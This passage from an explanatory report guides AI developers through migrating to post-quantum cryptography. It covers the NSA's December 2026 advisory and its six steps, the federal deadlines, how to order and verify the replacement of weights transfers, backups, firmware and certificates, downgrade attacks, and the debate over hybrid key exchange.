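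Training without pooling the notes would not fully protect them from an attacker who has recorded the traffic. Hospitals usually use elliptic curves to agree on the secret numbers for secure aggregation, so the attacker could work out those numbers from the recorded messages and recover each update. In multi-party computation, the attacker could decrypt the shares sent to both servers and add them to get the original data.

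### Deletion, retention and pseudonyms

A developer can limit the damage from a broken cipher by keeping less data. Deleting data helps only if the developer erases the encrypted files. If it deletes only the key, anyone who obtains the ciphertext can still read it after finding a way to break the encryption.

The developer also has to find and delete every copy, including samples that researchers saved for experiments. It can require the labelling company by contract to delete its copy, but cannot easily check that the company has done so. Deletion does not affect transfers that an attacker has recorded, or passages that a model has memorised. The only sure way to remove a patient's notes from a model is to train it again without them.

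Keeping data for a shorter time limits how much an intruder can find at once. If a company collects identity videos at a steady rate, keeping them for three months instead of three years leaves a twelfth as many to steal. It may not need the videos at all once it has checked who someone is. However, developers have reasons to keep training data, such as repeating an experiment or proving they had a licence. A court can also prevent deletion, as in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case.

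The hospital can replace patients' names with pseudonyms before it sends the notes. The safest pseudonyms are random codes, because only a list kept at the hospital links them to patients. A hash of a patient's Social Security number also looks random, but an ordinary computer can hash all one billion possible nine-digit numbers in minutes and find the match. Encrypting the number prevents this only while the key stays secret and the cipher remains unbroken.

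Removing names and numbers is not enough to hide patients' identities. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex could single out 87 per cent of Americans. A doctor's note may also mention a rare disease or the patient's employer, so the hospital has to remove such details or make them less precise, for example by giving an age range instead of a birth date. This loses some medical information and is hard to do for recordings of faces and voices. But unlike encryption, pseudonyms still protect patients while contractors read the notes, or if a model repeats them.

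## Replacing a standard that has been weakened

When an encryption standard becomes unsafe, a developer has to find every place that uses it, install a replacement, and configure its machines to reject the old method. The NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, is a checklist for this work.

### The NSA's six steps

The NSA wrote the advisory for national security systems and the companies that supply the US military, so it does not bind an AI developer that runs no classified systems. But the steps concern ordinary servers, certificates and software, and all six are useful to such a developer. They run in this order, according to TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica*, an Italian account of the advisory:

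1. List everything that uses cryptography, including TLS, remote logins, certificates, Wi-Fi and code signing. Flag any algorithm that is on neither of the NSA's two approved lists. An AI developer should add the wrapped data keys stored beside its checkpoints and the attestations its key service accepts.

2. Move TLS servers and load balancers to TLS 1.3 with post-quantum key agreement, and remove the weaker curves. An AI developer can use the middle-sized version of ML-KEM where a partner supports nothing larger.

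3. Set up certificate authorities and roots of trust that can handle the new algorithms. Until that is possible, the NSA accepts P-384 or RSA keys of 3,072 bits. A developer can do this for the certificates it issues to its own machines. Its public website has to wait, because no publicly trusted authority offers post-quantum certificates yet, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*.

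4. Reissue certificates, sign software and firmware again with the new algorithms, and delete outdated authorities from the list that each machine trusts. Every certificate should have a named owner. All of this applies to an AI developer.

5. Install suppliers' updates and switch on the post-quantum features in them, starting with systems that face the internet. This applies too, but for HSMs and network equipment the developer depends on the manufacturers.

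6. Isolate whatever can't be upgraded, watch its traffic for old algorithms, and plan to replace it. For an AI developer, this mostly means older hardware.

An algorithm flagged in the first step may still be sound. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*), so its lists can omit sound ones. The developer still has to decide what to do about each flagged system.

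Some steps can't start until others are finished, such as issuing new certificates, which requires an authority to sign them. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, therefore distinguishes between starting immediately and finishing immediately, and warns that organisations that try to finish at once will cause outages. Certified products are also scarce. Only 16 post-quantum implementations held FIPS 140-3 certificates in September. A developer without government customers can use uncertified software, but should then look for other evidence that the code is correct.

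### The deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, on 22 June 2026. Two days later Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told federal agencies how to carry it out. His memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules.

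| Deadline | Who has to meet it | What they have to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers of new equipment for national security systems | Buying only equipment with quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic, by their own promise | Moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2 January 2030 | Federal agencies | Support for TLS 1.3 |
| End of 2030 | Federal agencies | Post-quantum key agreement on priority systems |
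| 2031 | Federal agencies | Post-quantum signatures on priority systems |
| 2035 | Federal agencies | The remaining systems |

The priority systems are those an agency has classed as high-value or high-impact, those with very sensitive data, and any others that a quantum computer would particularly endanger. Under Vought's memo, the federal deadline moves from 2035 to 2030 only for key agreement on these systems, although *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the deadline for completing the transition.

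These dates may soon change. In October, NIST settled on deprecating RSA and elliptic curves at every key size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. On 3 December, NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST did not name the algorithms that worried it.

The federal deadlines don't directly bind private AI developers, though a developer that sells to agencies will face them as contract terms. The promise by OpenAI and Anthropic is more than three years ahead of the first federal deadline for key agreement. They can also keep it more easily than a government department could, because they run newer systems and control both ends of many connections.

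Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the two companies have kept the promise, because in their joint statement the companies did not define which systems are critical or say whether "our own systems" includes rented machines and the permanent start-up programs in chips. A useful progress report would list every system that still accepts an old method, with a reason and an end date for each.

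### Five systems in order

Suppose an AI developer starts work on 1 January 2027. All its systems depend on P-256 or Curve25519 alone, and it wrapped the data keys of its old backups with a P-256 public key. The backups include patients' notes that a hospital licensed for training.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether a developer has started replacing a standard in time. The developer adds how long a secret must last to how long the replacement will take. If an attack arrives within that total time, the developer has started too late. Signatures don't keep anything secret, so only the replacement time counts for them. The durations below are invented but plausible.

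| System | How long the secret matters | Can an attacker record it? | Time to replace | The old method has to hold until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight transfers | 3 years | Yes | 1 month | January 2030 |
| Old backups | 30 years | Only by copying stored files | 2 months | February 2057 |
| Firmware roots | No secret | No | 4 years | December 2030 |
| Internal certificates | No secret | No | 6 months | June 2027 |
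| Public website | 1 year | Yes | 1 month | January 2028 |

The last column would put the backups first, but the developer should also ask what another month's delay would cost. A sensible order is:

1. Weight transfers. Anyone who taps the line can record them, each recording is a permanent loss, and the remedy is mostly a change of settings at both ends.

2. Old backups. A thief has to break in to copy these files, which makes the loss less likely than a recording, but the notes stay sensitive for decades. The developer should delete the backups it doesn't need and rewrap the data keys of the rest. Vought likewise tells agencies to find long-lived sensitive data and encrypt it again.

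3. Firmware roots. The developer will finish these last, so it can't afford to start late. On the first day it can stop buying servers and HSMs whose permanent start-up program can check only elliptic-curve signatures. If it waits a year to make that rule, it will finish in December 2031 instead of December 2030.

4. Internal certificates. An attacker who forges one needs access to the network while the connection is live, and the job takes only six months.

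5. The public website. Its secrets are the least valuable of the five. The key agreement takes so little work that the developer will probably fix it in the same month as the weight transfers anyway.

The order of replacement depends on the assumptions. If customers discuss their health with the model through the website, those conversations could stay sensitive for decades, so the website belongs at the top with the weight transfers. If the developer thinks a state can already compute P-256 private keys, the internal certificates move up to second, because the state could use forged ones today. The developer could then issue P-384 certificates within weeks as a stopgap and replace them with ML-DSA certificates later.

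Mozilla's engineers assume that well-resourced states could now break at least one widely used public-key method, although nobody has told Mozilla what the companies found. They call this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. The weights of a frontier model would be such a target.

### Switching off the old method

Firefox has supported hybrid key exchange since October 2024, but by December 2026 it protected only 52 per cent of the browser's TLS connections. The method works only when both ends support it, and most of the other connections went to servers that did not, so they used an older method. Even when both ends support the new method, a wrong setting can bring back the older one without any visible error as long as both still accept it.

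An attacker can also force a connection to use the weaker standard, which cryptographers call a downgrade attack. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so early web software included RSA with 512-bit keys for foreign customers. Many websites still accepted these keys in 2015, when researchers published the FREAK attack. An attacker who intercepted the connection changed the browser's request to ask for the weak encryption, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. A bug in several browsers made them accept this key, even though both the browser and the server supported stronger ones. The attacker could then compute the private key in a few hours on rented machines.

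In TLS 1.3, the server's signature covers the list of methods the client offered. If an attacker deletes the hybrid from the list, the signature no longer matches. This protection fails if the attacker can forge the server's signature.

Attackers can exploit a weakened algorithm in signatures and stored keys without tampering with a negotiation between two parties. If a server accepts certificates signed with either ML-DSA or P-256, someone who can break P-256 can present a certificate with a forged P-256 signature. If a backup contains the same data key wrapped under both an old public key and a new one, a thief who can break the old key can recover the data key.

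The developer can remove an old method without causing an outage if it does so gradually:

1. Enable the new method next to the old one.
2. Record which method each connection uses, for long enough to include monthly jobs and rarely used machines.
3. Upgrade or isolate every machine that still uses the old method.
4. Refuse the old method on a few servers, then on all of them.
5. Delete the old keys and trusted authorities, so that a later change of settings can't bring them back.

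Whoever judges the work finished should test whether each system refuses the old method. A successful connection with the new one proves too little.

| System | Test | Sign that the work is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Weight transfers | Connect from a test machine that offers only X25519 | The connection fails |
| Old backups | Search every copy for data keys wrapped under the old public key | None remain |
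| Firmware roots | Offer the device a test update signed only with the old key | The device rejects it |
| Internal certificates | Present a certificate from the old authority to each server | Every server refuses it |
| Public website | Connect with a current browser | The connection uses the hybrid |

The website's test is weaker because a public site can't refuse every visitor with old software. The developer should record that as an exception and keep sensitive pages on a stricter server. For the other systems, testing a sample of machines isn't enough, because an attacker can get in through one forgotten server that trusts the old authority. Vought therefore recommends automatic tools that scan networks and code.

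### Making the next replacement easier

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Vought asks agencies for software libraries that accept new algorithms as add-ons, algorithms chosen in a settings file instead of in the program, protocols that let two machines agree on a method, and key services and HSMs that handle several types of key. According to MeriTalk, the NSA adds in its press release that equipment needs spare memory and processing power for later algorithms.

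For stored weights, cryptographic agility can be as simple as a field beside each encrypted part that names its cipher and key-wrapping method. A program can then read both old and new checkpoints during a change. The field needs authentication, or an intruder could alter it to make the program use a weaker method. The settings file needs similar protection, because anyone who can edit it can switch an old elliptic curve back on.

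Agility therefore makes downgrade attacks possible. FREAK worked because TLS let the two sides choose from a long list of algorithms that still included weak ones. WireGuard, a program for encrypted private networks, prevents such attacks by offering no choice of algorithms. But if one of its algorithms fails, everyone has to install a new version. This makes an emergency harder to handle, since two companies that connect through WireGuard have to upgrade at about the same time.

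An AI developer can combine the two approaches by using software that supports several methods and configuring it to allow only one for each purpose. It should also practise switching methods, for example by replacing the signature algorithm on a test cluster once a year and timing the change. A quick replacement in such a test is better evidence of agility than a vendor's claim that its software is agile.

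### One method or two

Cryptographers have argued for years over whether to keep elliptic-curve key exchange alongside ML-KEM during the transition to post-quantum cryptography. A hybrid of the two protects a connection unless an attacker breaks both, while ML-KEM alone is simpler and gives programmers fewer chances to make mistakes.

The history of SIKE, a post-quantum method that reached the fourth round of NIST's competition, supports the use of hybrids. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one version of it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic three years earlier, but in a hybrid with X25519, so anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break X25519 to read them. A hybrid also helps if the newer method's mathematics is sound but its code contains a mistake.

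The NSA preferred ML-KEM alone. Wang writes that the NSA and GCHQ said they would buy only products that supported post-quantum methods without an elliptic curve. They objected that hybrids, which use both, are less efficient and more complex. The lost efficiency hardly matters for large transfers, but the complexity does, because programmers have to combine the two secrets correctly, test more combinations, and eventually migrate a second time to remove the curve. Vought allows federal agencies to use hybrids but calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh the drawbacks first.

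Bernstein, who designed Curve25519, distrusts the NSA's motives. He has written a series of posts about its role in the IETF, which sets internet standards, most recently *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026). In the first post, from October 2025, he asks whether an attacker can simply buy the standardisation of weakened cryptography.

In December 2026 the NSA conditionally accepted hybrids. Valsorda quotes its advisory: "If needing a hybrid key exchange, configure according to IETF RFC 10024 specifications." He takes this to include the popular hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768. A stricter reading could allow only P-384 with ML-KEM-1024, the one hybrid in that standard whose halves are both on the NSA's approved lists. Ivezic reports that NIST has also confirmed that hybrids can get federal certification, which removes a practical obstacle for companies that need it.

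Only the hybrid with P-384 still provides a second layer of protection against an attacker who can already break 256-bit curves. The added complexity is small if the developer uses a well-tested TLS library instead of designing its own combination.

Combining two signatures takes more care than combining two key agreements. Vought specifies that the receiver must check both signatures. A program that accepts a file when either signature is valid is only as secure as the weaker algorithm. For firmware, a developer could require an ML-DSA signature and one from SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies on hash functions instead of lattices. SLH-DSA signatures can be tens of kilobytes long and are slow to produce, but a developer doesn't sign firmware often.

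### Advice from an agency that subverted a standard

In 2026, the NSA, which had promoted Dual EC, became the main source of technical advice on replacing weakened encryption. Soghoian, a privacy researcher, writes that much of the cryptographic community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, but that the agency has been more useful than NIST in this case. The cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

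Outsiders can check most of the reasons for following the advice. Taking an inventory, using a current version of TLS and removing old algorithms would be good practice whatever the NSA's motives were. The replacements came from an open competition, and independent reviewers at CIRG also recommend them. ML-KEM has no equivalent of the suspicious points in Dual EC. A public hash function generates each key's table of coefficients from a fresh random seed, so a designer had no fixed table in which to hide a secret number.

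The United States will also use these algorithms for its own classified information. This is limited evidence that they have not been deliberately weakened, because a state could safely use an algorithm with a back door that only it could open. The evidence is stronger for ML-KEM, because nobody has found a place in it for such a back door, and any rival who discovered a weakness in the lattice mathematics could use it too.

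Wang goes further and argues that the NSA can now be trusted when it says an algorithm is secure, because AI models in other countries would soon uncover anything it concealed. Developers shouldn't rely on this, because an attack kept secret for even two years could expose a generation of weights.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Soghoian describes the process as biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, the NSA could discover an attack on lattice-based cryptography and have no formal duty to consider telling the public.

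A developer can follow the six steps and still protect itself against that possibility:

- It can use the P-384 hybrid for weight transfers, so that a secret attack on lattices alone is not enough.
- For the few most valuable transfers, it can encrypt the files first and deliver the key by hand.
- It can require two unrelated signatures on firmware and on updates to its encryption libraries.
- It can choose ML-KEM software with a published proof of correctness, as Firefox does, and follow the open research on lattices instead of waiting for an official warning.

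These safeguards conflict with Vought's official advice that agencies avoid protocols based on symmetric keys. Vought gives no reason for the advice, which makes sense for a department with thousands of partners but not for a developer that shares keys with two or three cloud providers.

The developer should finish the basic work before adding the safeguards. A second signature on firmware does little while the servers still send weights over X25519 alone. Valsorda wants engineers to put the migration ahead of all other cryptographic work, but he says that flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine might still matter more.
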